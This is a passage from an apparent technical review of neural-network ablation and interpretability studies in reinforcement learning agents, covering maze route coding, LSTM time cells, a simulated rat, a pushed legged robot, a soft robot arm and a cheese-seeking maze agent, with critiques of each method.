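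Liu and Borisyuk recorded this layer's activity over 100 test episodes and mapped it with UMAP. In well-trained agents, the points often separated by route. Even at similar places in the maze, the activity tended to differ depending on whether the agent went on to take the shortcut or the long way.

They then measured the separation in the full 64-dimensional space. If $u_i$ are the layer's states on the way to the shortcut and $v_j$ its states on the way to the long entrance, the separation is

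$$W = \frac{1}{N D}\,\min \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert u_i - v_j \rVert$$

The minimum is over all ways of pairing the states from one route with states from the other. $N$ is the number of pairs, and $D$ is the largest distance between any two states in the recording. The separation grew during training, and agents with a higher separation used the shortcut more.

The pink wall could explain this even if the agents had no memory or plan. A skilled agent takes the shortcut whenever it is open, so it sees the pink wall only when it goes the long way. Liu and Borisyuk repeated the measurement using only episodes with an open shortcut. They also made every agent repeat the recorded actions of one agent that took the shortcut about 60% of the time, so all agents received the same inputs at every stage of training. The separation still grew, so changes in the networks must account for at least some of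 it. But agents that had often met the open shortcut in training now differed less, or not at all, from agents that had rarely met it, which suggests that the earlier differences came partly from behaviour.

Liu and Borisyuk conclude that the networks encode the planned route. This is plausible, but an agent heading for the shortcut usually faces a different direction from one heading for the long entrance, so the two see different walls from the same place. A stricter comparison would use only pairs of moments with the same view and different pasts, so that any difference in activity would have to come from memory. An experimenter could then swap the stored states between the two moments and let the agent continue, to test whether the difference affects the route. Liu and Borisyuk didn't intervene on the networks this way, but they propose ablating units as a next step.

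## Timing and memory agents: whether units that track time matter

Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, had already ablated units in recurrent agents to address a question from neuroscience. In animals' brains, time cells become active at a particular moment of a waiting period, while the activity of ramping cells rises or falls steadily throughout it. Many neuroscientists suspect that animals use these cells to keep track of time. Lin and colleagues found units of both types in their agents, but removing them did no more harm than removing random units. This is good evidence that tuning to time doesn't make a unit especially important. It is weaker evidence on whether the agents use these units to tell the time, because nearly every unit carried some information about time.

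### A timing task and a memory task

In the timing task, the agent receives two signals, separated by a delay of 20 time steps, and has to choose the longer one. Each signal lasts 10 to 40 steps, in multiples of five, and the two always differ in length. In the memory task, the agent receives a signal on the left or the right, waits 40 steps without any input, and then has to choose the other side. It needs to remember which side the signal was on but not how long it has waited.

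Lin and colleagues trained 50 agents on each task, each from a different random seed. In each agent, the actor and critic shared a recurrent layer of 128 LSTM (long short-term memory) units. An LSTM unit outputs an activation and also has a cell state, a stored value that it carries from step to step. Once the agents were right in over 90% of episodes, Lin and colleagues froze the weights and recorded the layer for 5,000 episodes.

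### What counts as a time cell

Both definitions, which come from work on animals, start from a unit's tuning curve, its average activity at each step of the period. A ramping cell is a unit whose tuning curve is nearly a straight line, with a correlation of at least 0.9 between the two. For time cells, the measure is temporal information:

$$I=\sum_t p(t)\,\lambda(t)\log_2\frac{\lambda(t)}{\bar\lambda}$$

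Here $\lambda(t)$ is the unit's average activity at step $t$, $\bar\lambda$ is its average over all steps, and $p(t)$ is the fraction of the recording that falls at step $t$. A unit with constant activity scores zero. A unit with activities of 5, 1, 1 and 1 over a four-step delay has an average of 2 and scores 0.90.

To test whether a score is higher than chance, Lin and colleagues shifted each episode's recording by a random number of steps, wrapping the end around to the beginning, and averaged again. The example unit's curve would then be close to 2 everywhere, and its score close to zero. A time cell must score higher than 99 of 100 such shuffled curves. Both types of cell must also have similar tuning curves in odd and even episodes. A unit can belong to both types.

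The test for time cells picks out any unit whose activity changes in much the same way in every episode, even if the network has no dedicated timing mechanism. During a delay without input, a recurrent network computes each state from the previous one. A unit can pass the test by halving its activation at every step, going from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 in each episode.

Almost all units in untrained networks counted as time cells, so finding time cells in a trained agent is no evidence that training produced them or that the agent needs them. The orderly sequence in plots of time cells is also weak evidence. Researchers sort the units by when their activity peaks, and Lin and colleagues point out that this sorting is bound to produce a sequence.

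Tuning to time can also reflect something else that changes during the delay. When Lin and colleagues let agents move around a triangular arena during the memory task, the units still looked like time cells and ramping cells. But randomising the agent's location in the analysis significantly reduced the information in the units' activity, whereas randomising the time did not.

Ramping cells are a better candidate for a clock. Untrained networks had none, and agents trained on the timing task had more than those trained on the memory task. But they may mainly serve the critic. Lin and colleagues also trained agents with separate recurrent networks for the actor and the critic. Many failed to learn the memory task, but in those that succeeded, the critic had ramping cells and the actor had almost none.

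This makes sense because the critic gives less weight to distant rewards. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Lin and colleagues used, a reward of 1 that is 40 steps away has a discounted value of $0.99^{40}\approx 0.67$, which rises almost linearly to 1 as the reward approaches. A ramping cell in a shared layer may therefore contribute to a value estimate that the agent no longer needs after training.

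### Lesioning and silencing

Lin and colleagues disabled units in two ways. In a lesion, they set a unit's activation and cell state to zero at every step. The other recurrent units received this zero at the next step, so the damage could spread through the layer. In silencing, they copied the recurrent layer's activity at each step, set the chosen units to zero in the copy, and passed it to the layers that choose the action. The recurrent layer itself ran normally, so the other units in it behaved as they would in an intact agent.

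A two-unit example shows the difference between lesioning and silencing a unit. Unit A stays at 1 while a signal lasts. Unit B adds A's previous activation to its own, so it counts the steps and reaches 3 after three of them. The next layer reads only B, so A affects the action only through B. If the experimenter lesions A, B stays at 0 and the agent loses its count. If the experimenter silences A, B still receives A's activation and reaches 3, so the action doesn't change.

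In the real agents, Lin and colleagues disabled from 5 to 125 of the 128 units, in steps of five. They drew the units from the time cells, the ramping cells or the whole layer, and repeated the draw 50 times for each agent and group.

| | Lesioning | Silencing |
|---|---|---|
| Time cells, ramping cells and random units compared | Similar harm | Similar harm |
| Number of units needed to lower performance | Fewer | Many more |

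The pattern was the same in both tasks. Lin and colleagues conclude that the units contribute largely by sustaining the recurrent activity that the agent uses to compute its actions, and that the later layers take input from many units at once.

The difference between lesioning and silencing supports this, but part of that difference may come from setting activations to zero. A lesion feeds an unnatural value back into the layer at every step, so small errors can build up over an episode of the timing task, which can last about 95 steps. Silencing disturbs only the current action. If the agents tolerated much larger lesions under mean ablation, the zeros would explain much of the difference.

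The distinction between the two methods also helps in judging studies without ablation. In *A deep reinforcement learning agent trained for interval timing*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to mark every fourth frame of a video. Most of its 256 recurrent units oscillated with a period of four frames, and those with the largest weights to the marking action oscillated most strongly. Pednekar and colleagues infer that these units drive the action. The weights are reasonable evidence of a direct effect, but they don't show how the units affect the rest of the recurrent layer, an effect that mattered more in Lin and colleagues' agents. The oscillation is unsurprising in a task that repeats every four frames. A test with a blank video is more informative, because the agent still earned the maximum reward and so must have been keeping time internally.

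### What equal harm leaves open

Equal harm would be stronger evidence if the groups of units had been clearly different. Lin and colleagues drew the random units from the whole layer, including its time cells and ramping cells. In the timing task, 5,889 of the 6,400 units across the 50 agents (92%) carried significant information about the combination of signal and elapsed time, so a random group of 20 would contain about 18 such units. When they ran out of time cells or ramping cells, they filled the group with other units. At 125 of the layer's 128 units, any two groups share at least 122. The experiment therefore shows that units labeled as time cells or ramping cells aren't especially important, but it doesn't show that the agent could do without information about time.

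Redundancy could produce the same result, since the order of removal hardly matters when many units are interchangeable. Averaging over 50 random draws could also hide the effect of a few very important units.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared more distinct groups of units in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*. Their agents had to pick the longest of three signals, using a layer of 50 units that each oscillate at their own speed. During a delay, the slow units' activity resembles that of time cells and ramping cells. Accuracy stayed high until about 20 units were gone when the fastest were removed first, but fell immediately when the slowest were removed first. The first 20 units removed in each order don't overlap. The units in this layer also don't feed into one another, so the damage couldn't spread as it did in the LSTM agents.

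The type of unit therefore mattered here. But removing any single unit made little difference, and the two units whose removal did the most harm were outside the time-cell sequence. Slow units may be important because they preserve a memory of earlier signals, whether or not they look like time cells. Agents that began training from random settings reached similar accuracy without an orderly sequence of time cells, which supports this reading.

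In a recurrent network, a larger lesion can do less harm than a smaller one. Fakhar and Hilgetag found that, of all the single connections in their Space Invaders network, cutting one from a unit to itself did the most damage. Removing the whole unit, along with that connection and ten others, did almost no harm. So even if removing a time cell does no harm, the intact agent may still use it.

An agent can have time cells without relying on them. Some of the clearest evidence comes from a simpler version of the memory task, in which the correct choice was always left. The agent had no need to measure time or remember the signal, but time cells and ramping cells still appeared. Lesions did little harm to its performance, though this may be partly because the task is very easy.

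Like tuning, strong activity is not a reliable guide to a unit's importance. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) disabled many combinations of units in a recurrent network that predicts a chaotic signal, and calculated each unit's contribution at every time step. One unit contributed heavily to the output even though its activity barely fluctuated, because later operations in the network transformed that activity.

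### Knowing the time and choosing wrongly

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the agent's errors came from losing track of time. They fitted a linear regression to estimate elapsed time from the recurrent layer's activity, using only timing-task episodes in which the agent chose correctly. The regression was just as accurate when the agent chose wrongly. *Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception* (Huang, Lin and Richards, 2022) had reported the same result in four agents with 512 recurrent units.

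They interpret this as a dissociation between encoding time and judging duration. The result makes a faulty clock an unlikely cause of most errors, but it doesn't show that the agent chooses without using the clock. To choose the longer signal, the agent has to measure the first one, remember its duration through the delay and the second signal, and compare the two. It could time the first signal accurately and still lose that measurement before the comparison. The agents made more errors when the two durations were close, so a memory error of a few steps could be enough to change the answer.

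A more direct test would change the agent's sense of time and observe its choice. An experimenter could replace the layer's state 20 steps into the first signal with its state from 30 steps into a signal of the same kind. If the agent uses the timing information in that state, it should judge the first signal to be about ten steps longer than it was.

### Two strategies in a navigating agent

In a later study of navigation, the choice of units to remove made a clear difference. Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 20 agents to find a goal on an 8-by-8 grid with a different object on each square. The objects changed places in every episode, and the agents had only rough estimates of where the goal and a few landmarks were. They could move to a neighbouring square by choosing either its direction or the object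 on it, but choosing the object required recognising it. When both methods were available, the agents chose directions on about 73% of steps and switched to objects more often near landmarks and the goal.

The agents had 100 recurrent LSTM units. Lan and colleagues measured how well each unit's cell state predicted the network's preferences among the four directions and among the four objects. They called the ten best predictors for directions "vector" units and the ten best for objects "transition" units. The ten that predicted both worst served as a control. (Some passages give 20 units per group, but the total of 600 units across 20 agents and three groups fits ten.)

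They then lesioned each group by setting its activations and cell states to zero. Losing the vector units added the most steps when the agent could choose only directions, and losing the transition units added the most when it could choose only objects. When both methods were available, agents without vector units chose directions less often, and agents without transition units chose objects less often.

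This is a much better double dissociation than the one in the pole and pendulum agents, because both lesions and both tests used the same network and the pattern held across 20 trained agents. Each lesion did more harm than the other in one of the tests, so the results can't be explained by one group of units being more important overall. But the lesions support only some of the study's claims.

| Claim | Evidence |
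|---|---|
| 23% of units respond to a region of the grid, 6% to landmarks and 66% to both | Correlation, from recorded activity |
| Vector units more often respond to a region alone, and transition units to landmarks | Correlation, from recorded activity |
| Vector units carry more information about the agent's position and the goal's, and transition units about whether a landmark or the goal is adjacent | Correlation, from decoding |
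| Vector units support choosing directions, and transition units support choosing objects | Intervention, from lesions |
| The units' spatial responses are what makes each strategy work | Correlation only |

Lan and colleagues present the lesions as a test of whether the response patterns affect navigation, but they selected units by how well each predicted the action rather than by its spatial response. The vector units might therefore matter for some reason unrelated to their spatial tuning. To test the tuning, an experimenter could lesion units that respond to a region of the grid and compare the effect with that of lesioning units that predict the action equally well but have no such response.

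Calling the groups modules also goes beyond the evidence. Picking the ten highest-scoring units from each of two rankings will produce two groups even if the scores vary smoothly across the layer. The control group is weak too, because units that hardly predict the action are likely to be the least harmful to remove. Random groups of ten would show how unusual the chosen units are. Since these were lesions, the damage could have spread through the recurrent layer. Silencing the same units would show whether the vector units influence the choice of direction themselves or maintain an estimate of position that other units use.

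## Walking bodies: a simulated rat and a four-legged robot

A walking agent has to coordinate a dozen joints or more, whereas a pole-balancing agent outputs one number at each step. This makes the walking agent's network harder to interpret, but the agent can also fail in more informative ways. For example, it may jump well but miss its target, or walk well until something knocks it sideways. Merel and colleagues silenced parts of a network that controls a simulated rat. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024), in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, did the same with a simulated robot's network while pushing the robot. The rat study describes its network more fully, but the robot study has better ablation tests because it measured one well-defined ability over many runs and compared the effects of silencing chosen units and random ones.

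### One network, four tasks

Merel and colleagues based the rat's body on measurements of laboratory rats. It has 38 controllable degrees of freedom, a small camera on the head, and senses for joint angles, touch and balance. One network learned four tasks:

- running along a corridor and jumping over gaps
- collecting blue orbs in a maze
- climbing out of a hilly bowl
- "two-tap", which means touching an orb with a forepaw and touching it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100.

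No signal identifies the task, so the network has to infer it from the camera image.

The network has two main parts, both made of LSTM units. The core receives the processed images and body senses, and training adjusts it only to improve the estimate of the return. The policy module receives the core's output and a direct copy of the sensory input, and produces the movements. This module has one to three layers, depending on the version. In recordings of 25 trials per task, the core's activity typically fluctuated over 1 to 10 seconds and the policy layers' activity over fractions of a second.

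### Comparing a layer with behaviour

Merel and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare a whole layer with a whole set of behavioural features, because correlating every unit with every joint would give thousands of numbers. They described the rat's behaviour at each moment by features such as joint angles, or movements within a certain range of speeds. They grouped the moments into 50 clusters with K-means and averaged each unit's activation over each cluster. They then measured how similar the clusters were to each other, once by the layer's activity and once by the behavioural features, and checked whether the two sets of similarities matched.

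The measure of the match is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ be a table with one row per cluster and one column per unit, and $Y$ a table with the same rows and one column per behavioural feature. After subtracting each column's average,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. This is the form in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). (The appendix to the rat study leaves out the square in the numerator. That must be a misprint, since the index would then halve whenever all the activations doubled.) *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables of similarities.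 It runs from 0 to 1.

With one unit and one feature, CKA is the square of Pearson's correlation. Suppose a unit's centred activations for three behaviours are 1, 0 and −1, and the feature's values are 1, −1 and 0. The numerator is $1^2$ and the denominator is $2\times 2$, so CKA is 0.25 and the correlation is 0.5.

CKA doesn't change when the units are reordered or the activation space is rotated. That avoids the problem with neighbouring units in the robot arm, but it also means CKA can't show which units matter. CKA scores can also depend on the type of network. *Universality and individuality* found that the scores of recurrent networks trained on the same task clustered by architecture.

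In the rat, activity in the policy layers matched fast movements (5 to 25 cycles per second) better than activity in the core did, and the core matched slow movements better than fast ones. Even the policy layer nearest the output didn't closely match the forces at the joints. The policy layers represented shared behaviours, such as running, in a fairly similar way across tasks, while the core's activity was largely distinct in each task. Merel and colleagues conclude that the core represents the situation and its value, and that the policy layers turn this into movements that several tasks can reuse.

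The network's design makes much of this likely in advance. Training adjusts the core only to predict the return, which depends on the task, and the core receives images of four places that look nothing alike. Merel and colleagues reasonably count the agreement with the training objectives as evidence for their methods. Finding out how much of the pattern comes from training would require calculating the same scores for an untrained network that receives the same observations.

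Merel and colleagues' evidence on sequences is harder to dismiss. During the two-tap interval, units in both parts peaked one after another. Sorting units by peak time always produces a sequence, as Lin and colleagues pointed out about time cells. For running, however, Merel and colleagues sorted the units by peak time in one task and kept that order when plotting the other tasks. The sequence was largely preserved, which sorting alone can't produce.

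### Silencing and driving the rat's network

Merel and colleagues then intervened on two separately trained agents during the two-tap task. These agents reliably reached the orb by rearing up or making a spinning jump. The researchers ranked the units by how strongly their activity changed during these movements and clamped the highest-ranked ones at their mean activity between the first and second taps.

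In both agents, silencing policy units disrupted movement more than silencing core units. Clamping 64 units of the final policy layer left one agent unable to do its spinning jump. When core units were clamped instead, it still jumped but sometimes missed the orb.

The difference in the amount of harm is weak evidence of separate roles. The final policy layer sits just before the output, so damage there affects the muscles directly, while after damage to the core the policy layers still receive their own copy of the sensory input. The difference in the kind of failure is stronger evidence, because one would expect well-formed but badly aimed jumps if the core supplied the goal and the policy layers supplied the movement. But Merel and colleagues illustrate this failure only with single trials and videos, and don't report how often the jumps missed or what happened when they clamped random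 units.

They also tried to evoke behaviour. They recorded the average course of a layer's cell states during a natural spin, then wrote those values into the layer while the agent was doing something else. This sometimes made the rat spin during the two-tap task, depending on its posture and what it was doing. The method worked more reliably in layers closer to the output. Writing the values into the core rarely produced a spin but occasionally produced dashes like those the rat makes when it searches the maze.

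Evoking a behaviour can be stronger evidence than abolishing one, because a disturbance is far more likely to break a jump than to produce a spin by accident. In the last policy layer, however, success is almost guaranteed, because that layer's activity determines the actions and replaying its activity from a spin is close to replaying the motor commands. The dashes are more interesting because the policy layers still had to turn the core's activity into movement. It is unclear how often the dashes occurred, and how often any large disturbance of the core would have produced them.

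### A robot and a defined push

Rush and colleagues studied a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot with three motors per leg. Every 20 milliseconds, its policy network receives 176 numbers, including the body's speed and tilt, the joint angles, the commanded speed and the height of the ground below. Two feedforward layers process these numbers and pass the result to 128 LSTM units, whose outputs determine the torques of the 12 motors.

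The test was a sideways force of 3.5 times the robot's body weight for 80 milliseconds while it walked at 2 metres per second. If nothing held the robot back, this would give it a sideways speed of

$$3.5 \times 9.8 \times 0.08 \approx 2.7 \text{ metres per second}$$

which is faster than it was walking. Rush and colleagues trained four policies, with or without rough terrain and with or without random pushes. Only the policy trained with both could reliably survive this test, although the pushes in its training never exceeded about a quarter of its body weight in any direction. It caught itself by swinging its right hind leg far out to the side.

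Averaged over its stride, the intact robot recovered from the push in 54.1% of runs. For the ablations, Rush and colleagues timed the push to the landing of the left front and right hind feet, when the intact robot recovered almost every time. This baseline of about 100% makes any harm from an ablation easy to see.

### Why the units were held at their average

During steady walking, each recurrent unit's activation rises and falls with the stride, so the layer's state traces a loop in activation space. Rush and colleagues ablated a unit by fixing its activation at its average over the stride cycle.

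Suppose two units oscillate between 2 and 4, a quarter of a cycle apart. Their joint state then circles the point (3, 3) at a distance of 1. Setting both units to zero would move the state to (0, 0), more than four units from the centre and far from anything the later layers normally receive. Setting both to their averages would move the state to the centre, which removes the rhythm without adding a large constant shift to the torques. Such a shift was probably the problem with zero ablation in the pole and robot-arm networks.

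The centre of the loop is still an unnatural state, since the walking robot never passes through it, but it is much closer to the natural ones.

### Choosing units by structure

Rush and colleagues started with the inputs, whose meaning is known. They overrode one input at a time, both during normal walking and during the push.

| Input overridden | Effect on normal walking | Recovery from the push |
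|---|---|---|
| Sideways velocity | More sideways slip | 0% |
| Roll rate | None visible | 12% |
| Roll angle | None visible | 55% |
| Forward velocity | Walks faster | 78% |
| Pitch rate | None visible | 99% |

Pushing the robot reveals that it needs to sense its roll rate, which is how fast it is tipping sideways. Ablating the roll rate has no obvious effect during normal walking, but makes the robot fall almost every time it is pushed.

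The result of ablating the forward velocity input can mislead. Rush and colleagues describe these ablations as fixing inputs at their mean, but they set this one to zero while the robot was moving. Zero is the normal reading for a robot standing still, so the network drove the legs harder, and the robot sped up until it fell. This shows how the network responds to a false speed reading rather than how it performs without speed information.

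The recurrent units have no meaningful order, so the only structural choice was to ablate all of them. The robot still walked at 1.6 metres per second, which shows that it needed only its current observations to walk and that memory just made it faster.

This doesn't hold for every walking network. In *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reset all 3,609 recurrent units of a simulated humanoid's controller to zero before every step. The intact controller succeeded in 19 of 21 conditions, but with the resets it failed in all 21 within 1.3 seconds.

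The comparison isn't quite fair, because the reset did more than erase memory. Each unit in this controller moves only part of the way towards its new value at each step:

$$h_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,h_t+\alpha\,\text{ReLU}(\text{input})$$

The fraction $\alpha$ ranges from about 0.15 to 0.71. With a steady input of 1, a unit with $\alpha = 0.15$ normally rises towards 1, but if the experimenter resets it before every step, it never exceeds 0.15. The motors therefore receive much weaker signals, which could make the robot fall even if it had no use for memory. Holding the carried state at its average would separate the effect of losing memory from the effect of weakening the signals.

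In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) found that less robust controllers kept walking with their recurrent states set to zero, and took this as a sign that they relied more on the senses and less on memory. But the robust policy of 2024 also walked without its recurrent activity, so this ability doesn't seem to be specific to less robust controllers. It's hard to be sure, because the two studies replaced the recurrent activity with different values.

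### Choosing units by gradient

To find units behind the recovery, Rush and colleagues began with the movement that saved the robot, the swing of the right hind leg. For each unit they calculated

$$h_i\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's activation, $u$ the torque at the right hind hip, and the derivative (the gradient) is the change in torque per small change in the activation. If the torque is a weighted sum of the units, the gradient is the unit's weight and the product is its share of the torque.

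They ranked the units by how much this product deviated from normal during the first stride after the push. A unit with a weight of 2 whose activation rises from 3 to 3.5 adds 1 to the torque, so it ranks above a unit with a weight of 0.5 whose activation stays at 10, which contributes a constant 5. This ranking suits an ablation that fixes units at their average activation, because such an ablation mainly removes the change.

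Ablating the four LSTM output units that stood out reduced recovery from 100% to 42%. Ablating output units in the order given by the gradient also did significantly more harm than ablating them at random, so the units ranked highly by the gradient matter more than most.

Choosing by gradient worked less well for the values that the LSTM carries from one step to the next. It was only slightly more harmful than choosing at random for the stored cell states, and less harmful than choosing at random for the previous step's outputs.

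This is understandable if the gradient covers only the current step, as it seems to. Suppose that a memory cell keeps 90% of its value from each step to the next, and that each unit of this value adds 0.1 to the torque at every step. The gradient of the current torque is 0.1, but the total effect over later steps is

$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 1$$

or ten times as much. A cell can also help the robot recover through some other joint, which the torque at one hip doesn't reveal.

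### Choosing units by random sampling

The third method needs no theory of how the robot recovers. Rush and colleagues ran 400 trials with the push, each with a different random set of eight units ablated. They then added eight more units to every set and ran the trials again, until all 128 units were gone. For each memory cell they calculated a conditional recovery rate, the share of successful trials among those in which that cell was ablated:

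$$R_i=\frac{\text{recoveries with cell } i \text{ ablated}}{\text{trials with cell } i \text{ ablated}}$$

This method can detect units that back each other up. Suppose that there are four cells and that the robot falls only if it loses both A and B. Removing any single cell doesn't make it fall. But when cells are removed in pairs, the robot stays up after losing two of the three pairs that include A, so A's rate is 67%. B's rate is also 67%, while C and D score 100%. Like the Shapley values from the Space Invaders network, the method averages over many combinations.

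The recovery rates are noisy when few cells are ablated. With eight of 128 cells ablated at a time, each cell is ablated in only about 25 of the 400 trials. If the true recovery rate is 80%, each estimate has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and among 128 cells a few will look important by chance. Ablating more cells at once gives more trials per cell, but each trial then includes more damage from other cells.

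Seven cells had clearly lower rates than the rest. When Rush and colleagues ablated only these seven, recovery fell from 100% to 3%. Random ablations did comparable harm only when they removed nearly all 128 cells, which rules out luck as the main explanation. This contrast with random units is about as clear as any from a study of this kind.

The gradient method had flagged only two of the seven. But the 42% and 3% figures don't show that sampling is better in general, because one test removed four output units and the other removed seven memory cells, and the two affect the robot by different routes. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, and is practical here only because the simulator runs hundreds of robots at once.

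### What the push adds, and what it leaves open

A drop in the return can have many causes, but the push has a known size, direction and timing, and the robot either falls or recovers. This is close to the single repeatable operation that Jonas and Kording wanted for lesion studies of the microprocessor, a suggestion that Rush and colleagues cite as an inspiration. The push also distinguishes walking from recovery within the same network. The robot can walk without its recurrent activity, but it can't recover from the push without seven particular memory cells.

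Ablating these seven cells did more harm than ablating even much larger random sets did on average. This is evidence against the possibility that any damage would spoil recovery first because recovery is harder than walking. But Rush and colleagues don't report how the robot walks when only the seven are ablated. Although it walks without any recurrent activity, it might still walk badly without these seven, since a small lesion can do more harm than a large one. With seven cells fixed and 121 still following the stride, the layer may enter combinations of activity that never occur in the intact robot.

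The ablation also began at the start of each run, before the push. If it changed the gait, the robot may already have been in a worse position when it was pushed. Starting the ablation at the moment of the push would rule this out.

The main limit is that Rush and colleagues chose the cells and tested them in the same scenario, with one policy, one walking speed, and a push of one strength from one side. The seven cells might help with balance in general, or only with recoveries that use the right hind leg. A push from the other side would show which, because cells for general balance should matter for pushes from either side. Cell numbers would not match in another training run, so repeating the study means searching again and checking whether recovery still depends on a small group of cells.

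### Loops in activation space

Both studies found that activity runs in loops during walking or running. Rush and colleagues call this unsurprising, since the legs move in cycles. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) also found recurring phases in a policy for HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. It is harder to tell whether a network produces the rhythm or its activity just reflects the movement of the legs.

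In biology, a central pattern generator is a circuit that can produce a rhythm without rhythmic input. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) attributes one to a four-legged robot's LSTM controller. In an open-loop test with the joint readings delayed by up to an extra 320 milliseconds, the LSTM's actions kept a steady rhythm of 5.3 cycles per second, while a feedforward network's actions shrank and lost their looping shape. This shows that the LSTM tolerates delay, but the delayed recording still contains the robot's rhythm, so a test with constant observations would give stronger evidence of a central pattern generator.

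Rush and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2023. When they set the input to zero, the recurrent state of their more robust controller spiralled towards one of two resting points. So the network didn't keep up a rhythm by itself, though a command to walk might have sustained one.

They also nudged the recurrent state during walking. A nudge along the loop permanently shifted the timing of the robot's stride, whereas the effect of a nudge across the loop soon faded. They compare this with findings in monkeys, but any stable oscillation behaves this way, because nothing restores the old timing once the state has moved along the loop. The experiment does show that the recurrent state influences the stride, even though the robot can walk without it.

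### Rotation in an arm that reaches

Reaching for a point isn't cyclic, so loops in a reaching network's activity can't simply reflect repeated steps. *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such loops in the controller of a soft robot arm with artificial muscles. The controller has 512 LSTM units and brings the tip of the arm to within 5 millimetres of its target on average.

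They used jPCA, a method from research on monkeys that Merel and colleagues had also applied to the rat. It first reduces the activity to a few dimensions with PCA, then fits the rule

$$\dot{x} = Mx, \qquad M^{\top} = -M$$

where $x$ is the layer's state and $\dot{x}$ its rate of change. The condition on $M$ allows only rotation. In two dimensions,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&-\omega\\ \omega&0\end{pmatrix}$$

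moves every point in a circle at $\omega$ radians per second. In the rat, the fastest rotation in the policy layers followed the stride, and the core's rotations were slower. In the arm, the recurrent layer rotated during single reaches, and the rule fitted it better than it fitted artificial data with the same general smoothness and correlations. Feedforward controllers rotated much less and also reached less accurately.

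When Chen and colleagues held the layer in the state corresponding to the main axis of the rotating plane, the arm moved roughly at right angles to the direction of the reach. They infer that the rotation produces sideways corrections.

The angle alone is weak evidence for this. In three dimensions, a randomly chosen direction has a 50% chance of lying within 30 degrees of perpendicular to any given line, so near-right angles are common anyway. The test also held the layer's state constant, so it shows how one axis affects the muscles but not how a rotation affects them.

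The ablation is more direct. Chen and colleagues scored each unit by its weight in the rotating plane multiplied by how closely its activity followed the rotation, then cut the connections of the top units without retraining. This raised the reaching error more than random cuts did, so these units matter for accuracy. But units with large swings in activity tend to score highly, and cutting them may do more harm whether or not they rotate. A better control would cut random units with equally large swings and equally strong output connections. If rotation specifically serves correction, cutting the top units should also harm sideways accuracy more than progress towards the target.

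### Cell types with known names

In all these networks, experimenters had to search for the units to remove. Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) avoided the search in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* by building the units in. They refined Merel and colleagues' rat body and gave it a rhythm circuit modelled on cell types in the mammalian spinal cord. They tuned this circuit by hand to produce a walk, a trot and a bound as speed increases, then froze it. Training adjusted only the parts that connect the circuit to the senses and muscles.

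V0 cells connect the left and right sides of the spinal cord and help the left and right legs alternate, while V3 cells help them move together. Mice that lack both kinds of V0 cell, V0v and V0d, can't trot, and their only remaining coordinated gait is the bound. Bhattasali and colleagues multiplied the output of both kinds by a factor $k$, from 1 (intact) down to 0 (ablated), at a speed where the intact simulated rat trots. They ran 30 trials for each of three trained models. The rat kept trotting until $k$ fell to about 0.35, and it was bounding by the time $k$ reached about 0.1. Silencing the V3 cells didn't disrupt the trot.

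Gradually reducing the output of the V0 cells shows that the trot stays normal at half output, which removing the cells outright would miss. An experimenter who halved the output might therefore conclude that the cells hardly matter.

The match with mice is encouraging, but it is little evidence of what training produced, because the ablated circuit was never trained. It shows that a gait change known from models without a body also occurs when the circuit has to move a body. V3 activity rises with speed and supports the bound, so ablating V3 in a trotting rat is a poor test of its effect. Repeating the ablation at a speed where the intact rat bounds would be a fairer test.

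## Maze and Sokoban agents: editing activations instead of deleting them

Bhattasali and colleagues knew the function of their V0 cells because they had built them in. In a trained network, nobody knows a unit's function beforehand, and deleting the unit shows at most that the agent needs it. Setting the unit's activation to a chosen value can test what that activation represents. Researchers have done this with agents that run through mazes and agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They wrote in activations that normally accompany a different goal or route, and the agents often pursued that goal or took that route. The success rate depended heavily on which levels the researchers chose and what they counted as a success.

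### Why write in a value

Suppose an agent stands at a fork with food on the left, and one unit outputs 1 for food on the left and −1 for food on the right. If the experimenter sets the unit to zero and the agent hesitates, the unit may encode which side the food is on. It may equally encode something about the walls, or the later layers may malfunction because the unit's usual activity is missing.

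If the experimenter sets the unit to −1 and the agent turns right, a general malfunction becomes an unlikely explanation. The unit could still be a command to turn rather than a record of where the food is. A maze where the path to food on the right begins with a left turn can distinguish the two. In that maze, setting the unit to −1 should make the agent turn left first if the unit records the food's location.

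### An agent that learned to find cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that another group had trained to find cheese in random mazes. The agent's network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. It receives an image of the maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of the four directions or staying still. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right, and reaching the cheese ended the episode with a reward of 10.

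When the cheese lay elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,200 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A regression on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after the regression accounted for the number of steps to it.

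### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

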